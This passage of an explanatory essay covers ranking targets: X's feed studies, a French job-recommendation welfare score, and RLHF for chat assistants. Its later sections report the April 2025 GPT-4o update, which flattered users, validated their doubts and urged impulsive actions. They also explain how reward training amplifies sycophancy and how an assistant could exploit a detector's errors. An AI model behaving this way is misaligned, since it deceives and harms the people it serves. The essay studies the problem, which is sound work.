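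Some of the changes respond to people who write posts to score well under the formula. In November 2026, X introduced labels for posts that seem designed to make people reply, share or click. X describes the label for replies this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one of the settings was not public. If it is, X has accepted that replies are weaker evidence once people write posts to get them. Facebook concluded much the same about engagement bait.

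It is hard to tell from the code how much difference the new model made in practice. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data. The transformer still learns from what people do on X, so if anger made people reply under the old system, the new one can learn that too. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, includes a comment that Musk no longer needs political preferences written into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible, but checking it requires examining the feeds, because the published code can't confirm it.

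### What the older feed showed people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this question on Twitter in February 2023, a few weeks before the company released its formula. The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

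For each tweet, people said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. If they thought the tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was and whether it attacked a political group. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers varied within the chronological feed.

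| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
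| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For 0.24 SD, the figure would be about 57%. Each difference is moderate in a single comparison, but people see many tweets in a day.

The last two rows matter most for the choice of target. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so it was better by the company's measures. But when asked directly, people only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This can't be because they chose to follow angry accounts, since the chronological feed came from the accounts they followed.

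The study covers a single period and an unrepresentative group. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%), and they had agreed to install an extension. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead, so they don't depend only on how participants read other people's emotions.

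The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors write the kinds of posts that rank well, so the algorithm influences the chronological feed too. Its true effect on what people see could be larger than the measured one.

### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers built a third feed from the same answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, less partisanship and fewer attacks on political opponents.

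Most of the political improvement came from the new feed showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. People who answer honestly about what they want to see may therefore get a calmer feed that more closely matches their own views.

Milli and colleagues changed the rule slightly so that when two tweets had the same answer, the one without hostility came first, instead of the order being random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without further narrowing the range of political views. It worked because an answer with only three possible values produces many ties. But the researchers had to choose hostility as the tiebreaker themselves, since the users' own preferences did not imply it.

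This part of the study was exploratory and drew from only twenty tweets, about half of which were included because Twitter expected people to react to them. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would be happy to read.

### Ranking by values

Another way to look beyond engagement is to ask people about their values rather than about individual posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, using a scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then compared the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds.

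Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, which the algorithm treats as interest. The finding is consistent with the 2023 audit, which used a different measure. Stanford HAI does not say when the team collected the feeds, so the finding may describe the system before or after X adopted the transformer.

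The team also made a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values. The scheme from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, described in the first section, lets a user weight several values at once. Suppose someone gives "caring" a weight of 1 and "power" −0.5. A post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores 4 − 1 = 3, and one rated 1 for caring and 6 for power scores 1 − 3 = −2.

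As on X, posts are ranked by a weighted sum, but the sum uses the values a post expresses instead of predicted actions, and the user sets the weights instead of the company. This settles who chooses the weights, but measurement is still a problem because a language model has to judge what a post expresses, and its ratings are labels like any others. A furious post accusing a politician of neglecting sick children could get a high rating for caring, so a feed sorted this way may not be calm.

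Epstein acknowledges that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than reflect a person's tastes, a risk that also appeared when the 2023 audit ranked tweets by stated preference. The team suggests that platforms might also promote posts whose values are shared across political divides, which would reintroduce a goal chosen by someone other than the user.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, which lets anyone with an account on the social network Bluesky inspect and change how their feed is ranked.

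### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Audits show what a feed contains, but measuring its effect on people requires an experiment. Two randomised studies on X have done this, both with feeds from before X published its transformer.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The method did not require X's cooperation, so other researchers can use it to test different ranking rules.

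In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on some political questions became more conservative. The researchers found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. The first study deliberately changed the amount of hostile content, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, so the two results are compatible. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had also found no significant effect of the ranking on this hostility.

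Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions. People had started following conservative activists while the ranked feed was on, and they kept following them after the switch. A company that drops its ranking formula will therefore still show people the accounts the formula led them to follow.

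## Job recommendations in France: deriving the score from the job seeker's welfare

Facebook and X staff chose how many points a reply or a like should add to a post's score. Another way to combine predictions is to describe how a person gains from a recommendation and derive the formula from that. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) did this with France Travail, the French public employment service, and compared the resulting rankings with others in two experiments.

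A job site can rank vacancies by how much a person would like the job or by their chance of getting it. Both matter, but they often conflict, and the goal of helping job seekers doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

### Deriving the score

In the model, a person comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply for each. A vacancy has a utility U, which is how much the person would value the job, and a chance p that an application succeeds. Applying takes effort, and a rejection is unpleasant. The lower the chance of success, the better the job has to be to justify these costs. The minimum utility worth applying for is

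U* = a + c / p

where c is the combined cost of applying and being rejected, and a depends mainly on how well off the person would be if they kept looking. If c is 0.1, a vacancy with p = 0.4 has to offer 0.25 more than a, while one with p = 0.05 has to offer 2 more.

The surplus, Δ, is U − U*. People also have reasons the site can't see, such as a friend who works at the firm, so the model adds a random taste shock, ε. The person applies if Δ + ε is above zero. Bied and colleagues assume ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread σ, so the chance that the person applies is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

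The expected gain from applying is p × (Δ + ε), since U* already includes the costs. A vacancy that the person ignores brings no gain. The average gain from showing a vacancy is therefore

Γ = p × average of max(Δ + ε, 0)

If Δ rises slightly, the gain rises by the same amount when the person would apply and stays at zero when they wouldn't. The average of max(Δ + ε, 0) therefore rises at a rate equal to the chance of an application. Adding up these small increases, starting from a surplus so low that nobody applies, gives

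Γ = p σ log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

This is the welfare score. Sorting by Γ gives the best list, because replacing any vacancy on the list with one with a higher Γ would increase the person's expected gain.

Engineers can't observe Δ, but they can do without it. If p_a is the chance of an application, log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) equals −log(1 − p_a). Apart from the constant σ, the score becomes

Γ = p × (−log(1 − p_a))

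Both quantities are ordinary target variables, which the site can learn to predict from its records of who applied and who got the job. The model of job search determines how to combine them.

### Three vacancies ranked four ways

Suppose σ is 1 and the site has three vacancies. The first job is attractive but hard to get, and the third is easy to get but few people want it.

| Vacancy | Hiring chance p | Surplus Δ | Chance of an application | Chance of a hire | Average surplus if the person applies | Welfare score Γ |
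|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.044 | 2.41 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.187 | 1.56 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 1.06 | 0.051 |

The chance of a hire is the hiring chance multiplied by the chance of an application. Multiplying it by the average surplus gives Γ.

Sorting by predicted applications ranks the vacancies 1, 2, 3. An application shows that the person thinks the job is worth applying for, but not how much they stand to gain, and 95% of applications for vacancy 1 fail. Sorting by the chance of being hired ranks them 3, 2, 1, so the top job is one that only 12% of people would apply for.

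Ranking by predicted hires takes both into account and gives the order 2, 3, 1. Out of 1,000 people who see each vacancy, 48 would get job 3 and 44 would get job 1. But this ranking treats all hires as equally valuable. People who get job 1 gain on average more than twice as much as those who get job 3, so the welfare order is 2, 1, 3.

Ranking by predicted hires agrees more closely with ranking by welfare when applications are rare. If we subtract 6 from each surplus, the chances of an application fall to 1.8%, 0.4% and 0.03%, and both methods rank the vacancies 2, 1, 3. When almost nobody applies, the few who apply have unusually strong personal reasons, and their average surplus is close to σ whichever vacancy they choose. Sorting by applications still puts vacancy 1 first, because it ignores the hiring chance.

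### Two existing rankings and a first experiment

France Travail already recommended vacancies by comparing them with the search criteria people gave when they registered. Bied and colleagues built a simplified version of its score with the same weights: 0.332 each for occupation and skills, 0.1 for distance, 0.066 for wages and smaller amounts for the rest. They treated this score as a signal of utility. When they estimated the weights from job seekers' applications in transport and logistics, distance counted slightly more than occupation, although the official weight for distance is less than a third of that for occupation.

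The researchers' other ranking came from Vadore.0, a neural network they had trained with a pairwise loss to score the job a person got above jobs the person didn't get. They treated its score as a signal of the person's chance of being hired.

The neural network did much better than the search criteria on the usual offline test. Among people who had found work, the job they took was in the network's top 100 about 57.5% of the time, and in the top 100 by search criteria about 5% of the time. The two rankings also had little in common. For a typical job seeker in transport and logistics, the network's top job ranked 381st by search criteria, and the top job by search criteria ranked 3,093rd by the network.

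In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, of whom 18,947 took part. Each participant received ten vacancies from one of five rankings, assigned at random. Two were the existing rankings, and three combined them. One of the combined rankings kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the highest hiring scores and sorted them by search criteria.

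People who got the search-criteria list clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies and applied for 0.46%. The click rate was 0.46 percentage points higher with Vadore.0 and 0.64 points higher with the half-and-half mixture. People rated vacancies from the mixture highest, at about 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for search criteria. Application rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and only three people were hired for a recommended job.

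The mixture got more clicks than Vadore.0, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by search criteria alone than against ranking by hiring predictions alone. It also shows that an offline test is a poor guide to how people will respond, since an elevenfold improvement in finding past hires raised the click rate by only about a tenth.

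### The second experiment

Bied and colleagues then built rankings closer to the welfare score. One predicted applications. Another, Vadore.2, predicted hires, using the application predictions and the separate search criteria among its features. They also mixed Vadore.2 with the search-criteria ranking. To separate the effect of the target from that of the learning method, they trained XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, to predict hires.

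In June 2023, the researchers emailed 150,000 people in the same region, and 30,973 took part. To estimate welfare, they used data from half of the participants to fit two formulas, one for the chance that a recommended vacancy gets an application and one for the chance that an application leads to a hire. They combined these into Γ and calculated its average for each ranking in the other half. They also calculated Γ for every available vacancy and took the ten vacancies with the highest values for each person as the best possible list.

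The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the search-criteria list. Welfare is the average Γ multiplied by 10,000, with σ set to 1.

| Ranking | Change in clicks | Change in applications | Estimated welfare | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | – | – | 0.323 | 24% |
| Hires (XGBoost) | +1.00 | +0.22 | 0.825 | 61% |
| Hires (Vadore.0) | +0.75 | +0.09 | 0.848 | 63% |
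| Mixture of Vadore.2 and search criteria | +1.14 | +0.22 | 0.990 | 73% |
| Applications | +1.28 | +0.38 | 1.116 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | +1.17 | +0.29 | 1.221 | 91% |
| Best possible list | – | – | 1.349 | 100% |

Ranking by predicted applications reached 83% of the estimated optimum, although it considers only whether people apply and ignores whether they get the job. The gap between behaviour and welfare was modest, probably because job seekers already consider their chances when they decide whether to apply. An application for a vacancy on this list had an estimated 1.36% chance of success, compared with 1.87% for Vadore.2 and 0.43% for the search-criteria list. This ranking had the highest estimated application rate, at 0.676%, compared with 0.250% for search criteria.

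The list based on stated preferences did worst. It combined general answers from registration with weights the employment service had chosen, so its result doesn't show that asking people is a bad idea. People who rated particular vacancies preferred those from the other rankings.

With application rates this low, the welfare score is almost the same as the chance of a hire. For the best possible list, the two averaged 1.349 and 1.342. Vadore.0 and XGBoost also aimed to predict hires but reached only about 60% of the optimum, probably because their predictions were less accurate. They learned only from hires, which are scarce, while Vadore.2 could also learn from applications, which are much more common.

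### How reliable the welfare estimates are

The best possible list comes first partly by definition, because the same model defines that list and measures performance against it. The list also contains the vacancies with the highest estimates out of thousands, and some of those estimates are high only by chance, so its true welfare is probably lower than 1.349.

The comparison may also favour some of the rankings, because the formulas used every algorithm's score except XGBoost's as evidence of how good a vacancy was. Vadore.2's score was the only significant predictor of whether an application succeeded, so the vacancies it ranked highly got high estimates.

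Recorded hires could have provided an independent check, but the experiment produced too few, only about 30, or roughly one per 10,000 recommendations. Vadore.2's hire rate was no higher than that of the search-criteria list (0.42 per 10,000), while the mixture's was about 1.5 and XGBoost's about 1.4. These differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't refute the welfare estimates, but they don't support putting Vadore.2 first either. The formula for successful applications also rests on these few hires. The reported interval for Vadore.2's welfare, 1.205 to 1.236, seems much too narrow to reflect that uncertainty.

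The evidence for the model's account of applications is stronger. Across both experiments, people were more likely to apply when a vacancy matched their criteria and when their chance of being hired was higher. The estimates imply that a rise in that chance from 2% to 6% offsets a fall of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 in the search-criteria score, which runs from 0 to 1. This calculation assumes that the rankings affected applications only through these two scores, but the lists could have differed in other ways that mattered to people.

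The model also assumes that people know their chances of being hired. If they overestimate their chances at prestigious jobs, they will apply for too many of them, and the site's estimate of the surplus will be too high. Some participants in the first experiment saw star ratings for how well a vacancy fitted their criteria and how likely they were to be hired. They rated the search-criteria vacancies 0.28 points lower, which suggests that they learned something new from the stars, although their clicks and applications did not detectably change.

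Another assumption is that job seekers are short-sighted, meaning they don't become choosier when recommendations improve. People who expect better vacancies next week may skip a mediocre one today. Bied and colleagues show that such people still gain from any list that helps short-sighted ones, but gain less. If people find jobs through the recommendations at a rate of 2% a month, and the rates at which they lose jobs and discount the future add up to another 2%, the gain is about half the short-sighted estimate. The best ranking also becomes harder to find, because it depends on how choosy people are, which in turn depends on the ranking.

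The score is calculated for each person separately and does not account for crowding. If the site sends 20 people to a vacancy because each of them alone would have a 30% chance of being hired, the predictions add up to six hires for a single post. A large service would have to limit how often it recommends each vacancy, so some people would get a lower-scoring list. The experiments could not measure this effect on employment because they had no group without recommendations. Γ also leaves out the welfare of employers.

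The assumption that taste shocks follow a logistic curve matters less. With that curve, the value of a hire differs by under 1% between a vacancy with a 1% chance of an application and one with a 0.1% chance. With a normal curve, a hire would be worth about 22% more for the first vacancy than for the second, which would make predicted hires a slightly worse guide to welfare, but still a good one.

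The experiments give good evidence that people respond better to rankings that draw on applications. The exact shares of the optimum are much less certain because they depend on the model and on very few hires.

### The inversion problem

Applications are evidence about welfare only because the model describes how people decide to apply. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) give that name to any task where the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or a judgement, but the data record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine measures how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because the speed of sound in water is known.

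More data of the same kind can't replace the model. Suppose a job seeker is 5% likely to apply to each of two vacancies, but an application to one succeeds 2% of the time and an application to the other 20%. Recording a million more applications wouldn't show which vacancy to recommend. That requires hiring records and a reason to multiply the chance of applying by the chance of success.

Someone who doesn't apply for a job may dislike it or may expect a rejection, and the missing application looks the same in both cases. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to work out an agent's goals from its actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes that problem as "famously" underspecified.

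The problem also affects systems that learn from experts. A model trained on radiologists' reports predicts what a radiologist would write, including the mistakes radiologists make when tired. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. They know of no medical system that corrects for this, and the data usually don't record how long the doctor had been working.

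Kleinberg et al. argue that balancing several objectives doesn't solve the problem if none of them measures what people want. This applies to a feed that adds up clicks, replies and viewing time. A partial solution can still help. For example, correcting for position bias in search improves rankings by using a simple model of where people look, without fully explaining why they click.

The French case is a mild example of the inversion problem. In the model, people always apply when it benefits them, so their applications omit only how much they gain and how likely they are to succeed. The gap between what people do and what benefits them can be much larger when they do things they would rather not do. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) attributes algorithms' failure to reflect preferences to psychological biases of this kind. *Functional Misalignment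 in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) adds that systems reinforce quick, emotional reactions by learning from them and showing people more of what provoked them.

### When people stay longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of people with inconsistent preferences, such as a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it. In the model, an online service's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can measure only how long they stay.

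In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, there is a chance s that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a chance m, which the researchers call "moreishness", that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next item, whatever the reflective side wants. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards. The time it takes could have produced a benefit of 1 elsewhere. On average,

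items per visit = 1 / (1 − s) + m / (1 − m)

net benefit = (v − 1) / (1 − s) − m / (1 − m)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part they don't. The table shows four versions of a service with v = 2.

| Version | s | m | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
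| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

In an experiment that measured visit length, the second and third versions would look equally good, although one raises the user's benefit from 5 to 8 and the other cuts it to 2. The fourth has the longest visits but leaves the user no better off than not visiting. If m rises any further, the reflective side decides not to visit at all and engagement drops from its highest level to zero, so a company that judged its changes by visit length would see them as successful until its users left.

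Longer visits aren't always a bad sign. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result if nothing on the service is very moreish and all items have about the same value. If the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with less value per item. For example, a series of long instructional videos can hold users' interest when one short video would have been enough.

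This helps to explain why ranking by applications worked fairly well in France. Applying for a job takes effort and can end in rejection, so few people do it without thought. On a site where people can apply to dozens of employers with one tap, applications would probably be a weaker sign of what they wanted. Bied and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold where recommendations have a stronger effect on applications.

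A service can collect other evidence to learn which situation it is in. It can check whether fewer people visit as visits get longer, or add a reminder to take a break and see how many leave. It can also ask people how long they want to stay. If they want five items and look at eight, the other three are due to impulse under the model, so m / (1 − m) = 3 and m is 0.75. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against only minimizing unwanted time, because that time is also zero for someone who never visits.

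## Chat assistants: human ratings as the target

Hospitals, feeds and job sites use scores to rank existing patients, posts and vacancies. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes something new each time, but the companies that build assistants still have to turn a goal into a number. They want an assistant that is helpful and honest, but no record contains a measure of either quality.

Developers of chat assistants use people's judgements of answers as the target. A rater may see two answers to the same message and choose the better one, or a user may press thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. These choices are the labels that a reward model learns to predict, and its output for an answer is the score. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

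### From choices to a reward

Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is an answer's reward. Training fits the rewards to the recorded choices by minimising the pairwise logistic loss described in the search section.

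Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what else is. Answer A goes along with the mistake and answer B corrects it. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = log(60/40), or 0.41. If 70 of 100 choose B over a third answer, C, then r(B) − r(C) is 0.85. The formula predicts that about 78% of people would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared those two. A limited number of comparisons can therefore produce a score for any answer, as long as people's choices fit on a single scale.

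Individual choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. With many raters, such random errors shrink the gap between two rewards but don't usually reverse it. Shared preferences are a bigger problem. Raters may choose A because it is friendlier, or because they believe its false claim about the Great Wall. The reward model then predicts their choices correctly but gives the false answer the higher score, so f is accurate and g is wrong.

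### Training against the reward

During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared. Training tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of this one.)

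If training found the exact optimum, the result would be

new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × e^(β × reward)

Suppose the starting model goes along with the Great Wall mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time.

| β | Goes along with the mistake after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

At β = 5, training stops at 65%, because moving to 94% would add 0.11 to the average reward but 0.16 to the penalty. At β = 10, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 94–6 split in the assistant's answers.

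Training also amplifies a preference for the correction. If 60 of 100 raters had chosen it, training at β = 5 would have cut the probability of the mistaken answer from 20% to 3%. Shapira and colleagues also show that there is little to amplify when the starting model already strongly favors the correct answer. If it had agreed with the mistake one time in a thousand, training at β = 5 with the original raters would have raised that rate to less than 1%.

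### Choosing an answer and writing one

A feed can show only posts that already exist, so after Facebook's formula began to favour angry posts, parties and publishers still had to write them. In a chat assistant, reinforcement learning directly changes the model that writes the responses.

A method called best-of-N lies between the two. The assistant drafts N answers, the reward model ranks them by score, and the top one is chosen. If each draft has a 20% chance of going along with the mistake, and such drafts always score higher than the others, the chosen answer does so 59% of the time with four drafts and 97% with sixteen. But each draft is something the starting model would have written.

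Reinforcement learning can shift the assistant's drafts towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons. The reward model then has to predict how people would judge these new kinds of answer. Testing it on held-out comparisons can't reveal bad predictions for them, because those comparisons contain the old kinds. Users also have less chance to work around a bad result. Someone scrolling through a badly ranked feed may find a better post further down, but a chat assistant normally gives one answer.

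### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human raters instead of improving the answers.

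By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding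 sycophancy in check".

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.35 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still scores higher when engineers test either change separately, but with both changes the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher.

Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it. The company launched the update because of the favourable figures, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

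OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, the training signal and the launch metric both rise, so the A/B tests offered little protection against this particular error. The same problem arises when search engineers use one language model both to train and to test a ranker. The offline and safety tests did not depend on users' approval, but they missed the flattery too, and only the testers sensed that something was off.

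OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over problems with deception, personality or other behaviour, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI had published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised that account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail in the later one.

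The explanation of the cause still comes from OpenAI itself. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. On memory, OpenAI said only that it makes sycophancy worse in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, provides independent evidence of this. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, each from an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Real memories are often less complete than these profiles, so the effect in everyday use could be different.

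### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Several experiments have tested the assumption behind OpenAI's explanation, that people tend to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or didn't. Those whose assistant took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Yet across the three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chats, those whose assistant had taken their side also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

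These figures may partly reflect a dislike of criticism, because the study had no neutral version of the assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that they told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment, people rated the flattering and neutral assistants about equally for practical advice.

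A rating therefore combines the quality of the advice with how the conversation felt, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which one the person was rewarding. Feeling understood can be part of being helped. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) valued ChatGPT's validation, while others said they could no longer trust its judgement.

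Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People using the flattering assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people using the neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. If OpenAI's "long-term satisfaction" means satisfaction with the assistant, giving it more weight could still favour flattery.

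The evidence from actual training data is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took answers from three public collections of human choices and used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

| Collection | Preferred answer agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less |
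|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this agreement was appropriate, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more likely to be the agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it was less likely to be the agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The preference therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what the company asks them to do.

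A small average preference can still be a problem. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60–40 split in the Great Wall example. Training can amplify a split of that size, and on some questions raters lean much further one way than the average suggests.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies received a higher average reward. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. RLHF can therefore make an assistant more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

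They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the Great Wall example, subtracting 0.41 would keep the mistaken answer at 20%. The method requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and the assistant could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### Other ways to state the target

Developers can also reward an assistant for following written principles, meeting a list of criteria or passing a check by a computer program.

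| Target | What the score records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | Which answer people prefer when they read it | Whether it is true, and how it affects them later |
| Written principles | Whether a language model thinks the answer follows them | What to do when the principles conflict or are vague |
| Rubric | Which listed features a language model finds in the answer | Faults that nobody listed |
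| Checkable answer | Whether a program accepts the result | How the model reached it, and anything the program doesn't test |

#### Written principles

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022, uses a fixed set of principles to guide training. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules can avoid the biases of human raters. But someone still has to turn each principle into instructions for the language model that acts as judge.

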